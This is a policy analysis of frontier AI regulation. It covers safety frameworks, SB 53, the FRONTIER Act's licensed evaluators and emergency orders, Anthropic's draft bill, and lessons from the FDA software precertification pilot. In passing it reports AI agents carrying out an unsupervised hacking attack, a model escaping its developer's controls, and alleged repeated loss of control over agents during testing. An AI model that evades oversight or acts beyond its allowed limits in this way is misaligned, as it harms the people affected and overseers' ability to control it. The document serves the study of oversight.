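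OpenAI says it divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release, and reviews safety before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behavior. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behavior, along with monitoring and filters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

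Several of these measures would satisfy company-level duties if a law imposed them. Control Room covers every frontier research job, and a board committee oversees the safety decisions. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems. Other measures apply to individual models, such as the tests a model must pass before employees may use it.

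The weak point is that insiders make the important decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, which settles disagreements about disclosure, consists of OpenAI leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group also recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. The EU code suggests a chief risk officer, who would at least not also be running research or products. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. SB 53 does not let California order a pause or decide whether a restart is safe.

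It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the September incident. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would be reportable only if the model had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack may not have been reportable either, because a cyberattack without human oversight counts as a catastrophic risk only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

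California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the July attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The allegations are unproven, and almost all of them concern the company's conduct. The complaint's caption cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. However, unfair-competition claims can be based on violations of other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53.

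The pause is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without being legally required to. But OpenAI paused after an embarrassing attack on another company, when regulators were already interested, so the pause is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if nobody outside knew.

### Principles and detailed rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from specific rules, such as "report within 72 hours", to broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Rules are more certain and easier to enforce because compliance is easy to check, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording rather than the purpose. Principles adapt better to change, but they cost more to enforce, and people can argue for years about whether a company has followed them. Lawmakers can choose how specific to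 make each requirement and can make it more specific later.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulators' own abilities. They expect the law to become more rule-based over time. Their advice depends on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
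- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

If these turn out to be wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a law with more rules might be better.

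The events of 2026 support the first two. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A detailed rule written that spring might well have required such an environment and little else. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. The company expects to revise the guidelines as it learns more.

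The fifth and sixth assumptions are harder to combine. A regulator that can't get information from a company can't judge its practices. California's attorney general had subpoena power, but according to the complaint, OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted documents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on prompts, to control the models they are testing. A regulator would need technical access as well as documents to judge whether such monitoring works. Detailed rules on what developers must hand over, and when, could therefore be useful from the start, even if the safety rules stay general.

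The state laws follow the first part of Schuett and colleagues' advice more than the second. They give developers wide discretion but don't require any regulator to decide whether a framework is good enough. They also contain no general requirement to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Signatories of the EU code must set their own standard for acceptable risk in advance and proceed only if the model meets it. They must also defend that standard to the AI Office.

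### Frameworks that companies write and change

A developer in California could publish a weak safety framework and follow it without breaking any law. It could also weaken a good framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is the main criticism of laws built on safety frameworks, and critics can point to some examples of developers' conduct to support it.

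When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it added a provision allowing it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards more protective. The revision also dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, because OpenAI considered its other policies a better way to handle it.

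In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new version also added regular public risk reports.

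Some changes strengthen a framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again, this time while restricting what its research models could access. This came within weeks of the July attack, and a legislature could hardly have acted so quickly. A law that froze every framework would have prevented this improvement as well as any loosening.

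The companies' argument about competition may be sincere, and it is also convenient for them. If it is right, it is a good reason for binding rules, because a developer would have less to fear from taking precautions that all its domestic competitors also had to take, although competition from foreign developers would remain a problem.

Making frameworks enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. If OpenAI's enforceable framework guaranteed that jobs would stop within 35 seconds, taking a minute could lead to a fine. A competitor that promised to stop jobs "promptly" would risk much less, even if it took an hour. Lawyers will notice this, so frameworks may contain fewer numbers over time.

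In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older policy can go beyond the legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. Having two documents is a reasonable way to keep experimenting, but it also means OpenAI could argue that a promise found only in the *Preparedness Framework* isn't enforceable under SB 53. The state could answer that the law defines a framework by what it does, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the older policy fits that description. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would also apply to both documents.

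A legislature could reduce these problems by setting minimum contents for every framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' voluntary policies already share many features, including conditions for halting development, tests that don't underestimate a model's abilities, and internal and external oversight. If the law required these features, developers that already promise them would have to change fairly little, and they couldn't drop the promises later. The law could also let a developer strengthen its framework at once but require notice and an outside opinion before it removed a safeguard. Someone who understands the technology and doesn't work for the developer would then have to decide which changes weaken the framework.

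## Licensing developers or licensing their evaluators

A government could require developers to get a license before building frontier models, and have its own officials judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough. It could instead license private evaluators to make that judgment. The 2023 proposals mostly favored licensing developers, while the FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators.

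### Licences, registration, certificates and approvals

A developer licence allows a company to develop frontier AI, which it may not do without one. The regulator can refuse, suspend or withdraw the licence, or attach conditions to it, because of how the company behaves.

Registration is much weaker than licensing, because the company only files certain facts and the regulator must accept a complete filing. Certification is a finding, often by a private body, that a company or product meets a standard. A company without a certificate can usually stay in business. Approval covers a single model, and the developer must apply again for the next one.

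Driving involves all four. A driver needs a licence, which a court can take away for drunk driving. The car needs registration, which an office grants to anyone who has the right papers and pays the fee. A good crash-test rating is a kind of certificate, and in Europe an authority must approve each type of car before anyone may sell it.

People in the AI debate use these words loosely. The Center for American Progress described the events of June 2026 as licensing, although the government acted on individual models. The FRONTIER Act has a registration rule, much like New York's, that sounds like a licence. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but officials could not reject the statement on the grounds that the company is unsafe. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million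 a year, which a company of that size could easily pay.

### From a federal licence to private certification

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To keep the licence, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

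In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model bill for a federal Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reproduces some of its provisions, including those on hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. Congress enacted none of these proposals. Critics objected that licensing would protect companies that already had licences, and that a new agency would lack staff able to judge the work.

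Dean Ball's 2025 plan was partly an answer to both complaints. The government would license private bodies, and developers could choose to have one certify their safety practices. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The private body could withdraw a certificate, and the government could withdraw the private body's licence.

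The plan gives the certifier a penalty it can realistically use. If a developer loses its certificate, its chatbot keeps working and most customers won't notice, but the company faces the risk of lawsuits again.

The plan is weakest for the largest disasters. A lawsuit can't take more from a company than the company has, so protection from lawsuits is worth about the same to a developer whether the harm would be ten or a thousand times its assets. A developer that doubts anyone could prove its model caused a harm will also see little value in the protection. Because certification is voluntary, the least careful developers may never apply.

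The FRONTIER Act keeps Ball's two layers but changes the incentives. The government would license private evaluators, the largest developers would have to hire one, and the legal protection would go to the evaluator instead of the developer.

### What the evaluator does

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.

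The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The state laws have no equivalent. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. Developers in the top tier would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

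An IVO would examine the developer's framework, its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks. The assessment includes models the developer uses only in-house. The developer must provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, though it may impose reasonable security rules.

At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't receive the official version first and argue about it. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later decides that an earlier favorable finding no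 longer holds, it must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an additional assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

None of these steps clearly requires the developer to make the corrections. It must describe the action it "has taken or intends to take", and it faces a fine of up to $1 million a day if it misses the deadline or misrepresents its plans. But a developer that truthfully wrote that it intended to do nothing would be hard to fine. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might cover developers, but only evaluators hold a licence under the bill, so a developer could argue that the whole phrase applies only to evaluators.

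The list of finable violations also looks hastily drafted. It includes a subsection on how state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which places no duty on developers, but omits the subsection that requires developers to keep records.

The rules on incidents are better than California's. A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's July and September incidents would probably both have counted as loss of control if the models were above the compute threshold. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, but the July bill has no whistleblower section to protect an employee who did.

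### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The IVO's yardstick is whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If B is the expected value of the benefits, and each possible catastrophe has probability p and cost H, a natural reading is

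B > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + p₃H₃ + …

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, so the model passes. An equally dangerous model with expected benefits of $50 billion fails. The standard therefore allows more danger from a more useful model. Drug regulators similarly accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. But the patient who bears the drug's risk also gets its benefit, whereas a person who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

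A developer can also meet this standard while neglecting cheap precautions. In the example, the model would pass without a $1 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe, even though the safeguard's expected benefit would be $50 billion. An IVO could still recommend the safeguard, but the bill calls for corrections that are "necessary" to reach the acceptable level, and this one isn't. Congress could fix that by also requiring any precaution that costs little compared with the risk it removes.

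The comparison also leaves out many harms. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model provides weapons help that isn't publicly available, carries out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The benefits have no such limits, so the comparison would include every dollar a model saved its honest users but exclude $5 billion of damage from a thousand unrelated frauds costing $5 million each.

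This standard is about a model, even though the evaluator examines a company. An IVO that finds an understaffed security team must estimate how much that changes the probability of catastrophe. The bill leaves each licence applicant to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. In practice, the methods of the first few successful applicants may become the standard.

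### How an evaluator can lose its licence

To get a licence, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence upon finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan so far that it can't do its job properly.
- A material change compromises its independence.
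- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other obligations under the bill.
- Models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation.

Under an exception to the last ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems, but also some reason to report too many. A long list of recommendations protects the evaluator later, but it can make the few important ones easy to miss.

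Losing its licence is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill bans knowing misrepresentation in an IVO's reports but sets no fine for it. People harmed in a catastrophe can sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection applies if the IVO had a licence at the time of the assessment, even if the licence is later revoked. There is a decent argument for some immunity, since no evaluator could pay for a billion-dollar disaster and few would enter the business if they had to. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, which liability capped at a multiple of the evaluator's fees would discourage.

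Revocation may be hard to use when there are few evaluators. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, was convicted of obstruction of justice in 2002, gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed. When prosecutors had a case against KPMG three years later, only four large firms were left, and the prosecutors settled for a fine and a promise of reform. If only three IVOs could assess frontier developers, an Under Secretary would hesitate to remove one. The bill makes revocation mandatory once the Under Secretary makes the relevant finding, but a reluctant official can delay that finding. The bill also sets no deadline for a developer to replace an evaluator that has lost its licence.

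### Emergency orders against a single model

The bill's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if its developer is too small to need an IVO. An order could cover training, release or internal use. It could also be partial, for example cutting off certain customers or allowing use only with a particular safeguard.

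The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before the order is issued, the developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds there is no time. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. A model could be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal.

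Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. Orders also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless they specify otherwise, to later models trained largely on its outputs. They bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. An order probably wouldn't bind an unaffiliated person who had downloaded published weights the month before.

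Acting this quickly reduces legal protection. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and the hearing before then would take place inside the department that issued the order. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and under this bill the government could impose and lift similar restrictions without a judge reviewing the evidence.

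In other respects the bill would improve on what happened in June. The Secretary would have to state a basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, which would stop them from stretching export control law to do so. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so an official could avoid it by citing a lesser danger, such as ordinary espionage.

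Even a provisional order would be too slow for an accident like OpenAI's in September, which was over within three hours. The power suits dangers that last for days or weeks, such as a released model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company then turned parts of the framework into a draft bill and privately showed the draft to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on October 16.

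Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The draft differs more from the Act in who checks the developer and who makes the decision.

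Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with Commerce but need no licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours run from when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, which could be weeks earlier if it discovered the danger early in a long assessment.

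To block the model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. That is a little unfair, because the court can't act unless it finds an imminent risk of great harm. Oddly, though, a judge who had found such a risk could still refuse the order because it would hurt the developer's customers.

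Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. But he thinks it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted and criticized his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft.

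After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, and any other developer would too. Going to court need not be slow, since judges in other fields issue temporary restraining orders within a day or two. But Commerce would have to prove a detailed technical case before anything stopped. A better compromise might let the Secretary act at once, as in the FRONTIER Act, but the order would expire after a week or two unless a judge had confirmed it.

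### The bills at the start of December 2026

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision adds corrective orders, meant to fill a gap in the July version, which had no step between recommending a correction and suspending a model. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan may lose some Republican support by dropping the override. Before she joined, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to LawAI.

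The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

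Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing regime for advanced models because the government would have to approve each one before release. That approval would apply to the model, so strictly speaking it is not a developer licence.

| Proposal | Who or what needs permission | Power over a single model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
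| FRONTIER Act, July version | Evaluators | Commerce can suspend or restrict it, for up to 45 days and then 90 at a time | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Not clear from the published reports | Government can block it | Summary released November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act | Not clear from the outline's announcement | Emergency authority to stop it | Discussion draft released December 2 |
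| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model | Government must approve it before release | New Senate bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody, though evaluators register | A court can block it at Commerce's request | Not introduced, under revision |

Every proposal, including those that mostly regulate companies, includes some power over individual models, so that someone can stop a dangerous one without waiting for the developer's next assessment.

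The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If developers comply, the auditors may start work before Congress sets standards for them.

### Penalties that a regulator would really use

Suppose a government licensed developers, and one with hundreds of millions of users ignored its evaluator for a year. Withdrawing the licence would cut off hospitals, software companies and schoolchildren on the same day, and the regulator would soon hear from members of Congress. The developer knows this, so it may not believe a threat to withdraw it.

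A severe penalty can deter less than a milder one if developers doubt that the regulator will impose it. Suppose the hypothetical lab from earlier, with revenue of $8 billion a year, would lose one year's revenue if its licence were revoked. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that the regulator would revoke the licence, its expected loss is $160 million. A fine of $1 million a day that the lab is sure it would have to pay comes to $365 million over a year.

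That fine may still be too small. If launching a model a month early is worth $100 million to the lab, it can pay $30 million in fines and still gain $70 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which is harder to treat as a cost of doing business. The $10 million daily penalty for defying an emergency order would take almost half of the lab's revenue, but it can apply only after such an order is issued.

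An order against one model is easier to use than withdrawing a licence, because customers can often switch to the developer's previous model. But it doesn't fix problems in the company itself. If a lab has no one with the authority to stop a runaway training job, suspending the model involved won't prevent the same problem with the next one. The Secretary also can't issue an order until danger is imminent.

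A licence can still be useful if the regulator has milder options than withdrawal. The regulator can easily refuse a licence to a newcomer with no customers, but being strict only with newcomers would protect incumbents, which is an old complaint about licensing. With an established company, the regulator could limit what the licence allows. In 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its governance and risk management. Customers kept their accounts, and the limit stayed in place until 2025.

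An equivalent order for an AI developer would leave its existing models running but forbid larger training runs until an evaluator was satisfied with its management. This would hurt the developer, because customers tend to leave for better models, but nobody would lose a service on the day the order took effect. Congress could authorize such orders directly, without requiring developers to hold a licence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to halt the training of a particular model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but gives the Secretary no similar power over a company that is merely badly run.

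## The FDA precertification pilot and the limits of its legal authority

A regulator needs legal authority to evaluate a company before it can restrict the company for being badly run. The FDA ran into this requirement in its precertification pilot, because it tried to evaluate the makers of medical software under a statute written for medical devices.

### Appraising the maker

Some software counts as a medical device in its own right, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its maker may want to update it every few weeks, but the FDA's device review system dates from 1976. When the pilot began, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb admitted that the agency's traditional approach was "not well suited" to digital health products, according to Covington's *FDA Initiates Software Precertification Pilot Program* (2017). The law firm described the pilot's goal as replacing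 product-by-product review with certification of developers.

Under the plan, FDA staff would first assess a company's culture of quality and development processes in an "excellence appraisal", then decide how much review each product needed. Low-risk software from an appraised company might need no review before sale, and riskier software would go through a shortened review, according to FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA’s Software Pre-Certification Program* (2019). The company would monitor how its products performed in real use after they went on sale. In effect, companies would show the FDA more of how they worked in exchange for faster permission to sell each product.

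Joining the pilot was voluntary, and no product reached the market through the new route. According to FDA's *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency also wanted to learn which legal powers a permanent program would need, so the legal obstacles it met were partly what the pilot was meant to find.

### The test against ordinary reviews

Under US law, a device needs "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA set out to check whether precertification could provide the same assurance as an ordinary review. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two kinds of test.

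In one test, FDA staff revisited applications the agency had already reviewed and tried using a summary of an appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. In the other, volunteers applied to sell new products through the ordinary process, while the FDA prepared a "mock" application from the appraisal and a streamlined review. Staff could compare the outcomes and the reasons for them. Permission to sell always depended on the ordinary review, so a flaw in the new method could not put an unsafe product on the market.

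Comparing decisions was a good way to test whether reviewers needed the documents that precertification would remove, but it could not show whether well-run companies handled later updates safely, which was a large part of the argument for appraising companies. To learn that, the FDA would have had to let some products skip review and then follow them for years.

The tests on old applications showed that reviewers could work with a short statement that a company was precertified, if they did not have to check the basis for it, or with a detailed report that they could examine themselves. A summary with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than it answered. Lenz (2022) pointed out in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the documents it replaced. The tests on new applications ran into legal problems.

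### Where device law got in the way

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Every device is subject to general controls, which place some duties on companies, including rules on how they manage quality. Class II devices can also need special controls written for their type, and class III devices need full approval before sale. But the agency's decision to let a product onto the market is about the device, and a finding that the company is trustworthy cannot replace it.

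FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) set out a way around this. The agency would keep the results of each appraisal in a confidential file, which the company's later applications could cite instead of repeating the material. Legally, precertification let a company file part of an application early. The FDA would still receive everything the statute required and would still have to decide on every device.

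The workaround depended on a route to market called De Novo. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market by being substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, which the law would otherwise put in class III. It suited the pilot because a De Novo decision lets the FDA write new special controls, and these could include practices it had reviewed during an appraisal. But few of the participants' products were new types of device, so the agency had few cases on which to test the approach.

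De Novo decisions also affect other companies. Suppose a participant made the first app that predicts asthma attacks from the sound of a cough. The FDA's decision would create a new device type, perhaps with special controls based on the participant's appraisal. A competitor with an equivalent app would then have to meet those controls, even if it had not joined the pilot. The 2019 plan tried to reserve some of the controls for companies that chose certification, but the FDA concluded in 2022 that it could not limit the resulting classifications to the pilot. The underlying rule is justified because patients need the same protection whichever app they buy, but it makes experimenting on a few companies very hard.

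The pilot had only nine participants because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, a federal agency needs clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The rule in the eCFR covers "soliciting" information as well as requiring it, so it applies to voluntary participants too. The FDA could have applied for clearance, but it would have had to settle its questions in advance, and it was deliberately keeping the early appraisals open-ended while it worked out what to ask.

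Finally, the FDA could not make participants provide information that existing law did not already require. Participants volunteered a great deal, but in different forms, which made it hard to develop a consistent method. The lack of authority would have become a bigger problem in a permanent program. The FDA was offering less review before sale in exchange for more information afterward, and a company whose product was performing poorly would have had a reason to stop volunteering it.

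The limit of nine participants and the side effects of the De Novo pathway mainly made the pilot hard to run. The need to decide on each device separately and the FDA's lack of authority to demand information would also have hampered a permanent program.

The FDA concluded that its model was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It called for new legislation that could supplement the existing routes to market but, as Lenz noted, did not explain what the legislation should contain. Apart from the legal problem, the agency found that an appraisal could not replace device-specific checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products.

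People had warned the FDA about its authority while the pilot was running. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that at least one medical technology group thought the agency should need approval from Congress, and several senators also raised doubts. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had given similar warnings, told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency had wasted years on a program it should have known was not feasible. That criticism seems partly fair, because the FDA could have learned most of the legal lessons from the statute, although the pilot did teach it about software companies.

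Thompson preferred to handle frequent updates through product-based regulation. Under this approach, a maker describes in advance how its software may change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote this method into device law in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended. The method works best when the maker can foresee the changes, which is harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a program that reads brain scans.

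### The FDA's direction in 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its proposals concentrate on the device rather than the company. In its announcement, the FDA described an approach loosely based on how physicians are trained and evaluated, in which a device would undergo standardized tests and then be shown to work in clinical settings. The test would cover the finished device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

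Like the pilot, though, the paper addresses what happens after sale. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorizes a device if the maker then monitors it closely. Monitoring might include repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing law but those for monitoring may need new powers. She adds that the agency has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

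According to the FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper it introduces is not meant to address whether the agency already has the necessary authority. The paper is not draft guidance, and the comment period ended on October 19. Leaving the question of legal authority for later is odd after the precertification pilot, although the FDA may reasonably want to decide what it needs before it asks Congress.

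The paper also deals with a gap that matters for frontier AI, which is that many medical products run on a model that another company can change without asking the product's maker. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially describe their models, so that device makers could refer to it in their applications. The file has to be voluntary because the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such", as quoted by Innolitics. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

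### Missing powers over AI developers

The FDA wanted to evaluate companies, but its detailed statute required it to evaluate devices. The United States has no general approval law for AI models, so an AI regulator's main problem is a lack of authority rather than a mismatched statute. Congress could base a new law on developers' conduct from the start. Until it does, the government has to rely on voluntary cooperation or stretch laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

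AI law also lacks the product review that made precertification attractive. Medical software companies wanted the status because it would spare them reviews that the law otherwise required. A company that lost the status would presumably have gone back to ordinary review. A regulator can easily use that penalty because it delays the company's next product without taking away anything that patients rely on. An AI developer has no required review to skip, so gaining or losing a similar status would make little difference to it.

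Congress could create this incentive by requiring a review of each new frontier model and exempting developers that pass a company-wide assessment. Congress would first have to set up a product-based system, including a rule for what counts as a new model. The FRONTIER Act needs no incentive because it makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers. A compulsory system needs several powers that the FDA already had or could do without, and the July version of the bill grants only some of them.

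A regulator needs a legal standard for the company itself. The bill partly repeats the FDA's mismatch because its standard of acceptable risk applies to models. A developer could admit that its security team was too small and still argue that all its models met that standard. Congress could instead require each developer to have the staff, controls and internal authority reasonably needed to manage catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment, but the House text does not expressly let the Under Secretary reach a different finding about the developer.

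The bill gives officials a stronger power to demand records than the pilot did. The Under Secretary and the attorney general can request the full assessment report on a top-tier developer and its supporting material. But the list of violations that carry a fine doesn't include refusing such a request, so the attorney general would have to ask a court for an injunction. The rules for the yearly audit of large developers also seem to conflict. One provision gives officials a redacted copy of the audit report on request, and another appears to require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

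The Paperwork Reduction Act could slow an AI regulator too, even though very few companies build frontier models. The version of the federal rule on the Department of Energy's website presumes that questions to all or most of an industry involve at least ten persons. The bill contains no exemption from the Act. A regulator could ask each developer different questions, but the FDA's experience suggests the answers would then be hard to compare.

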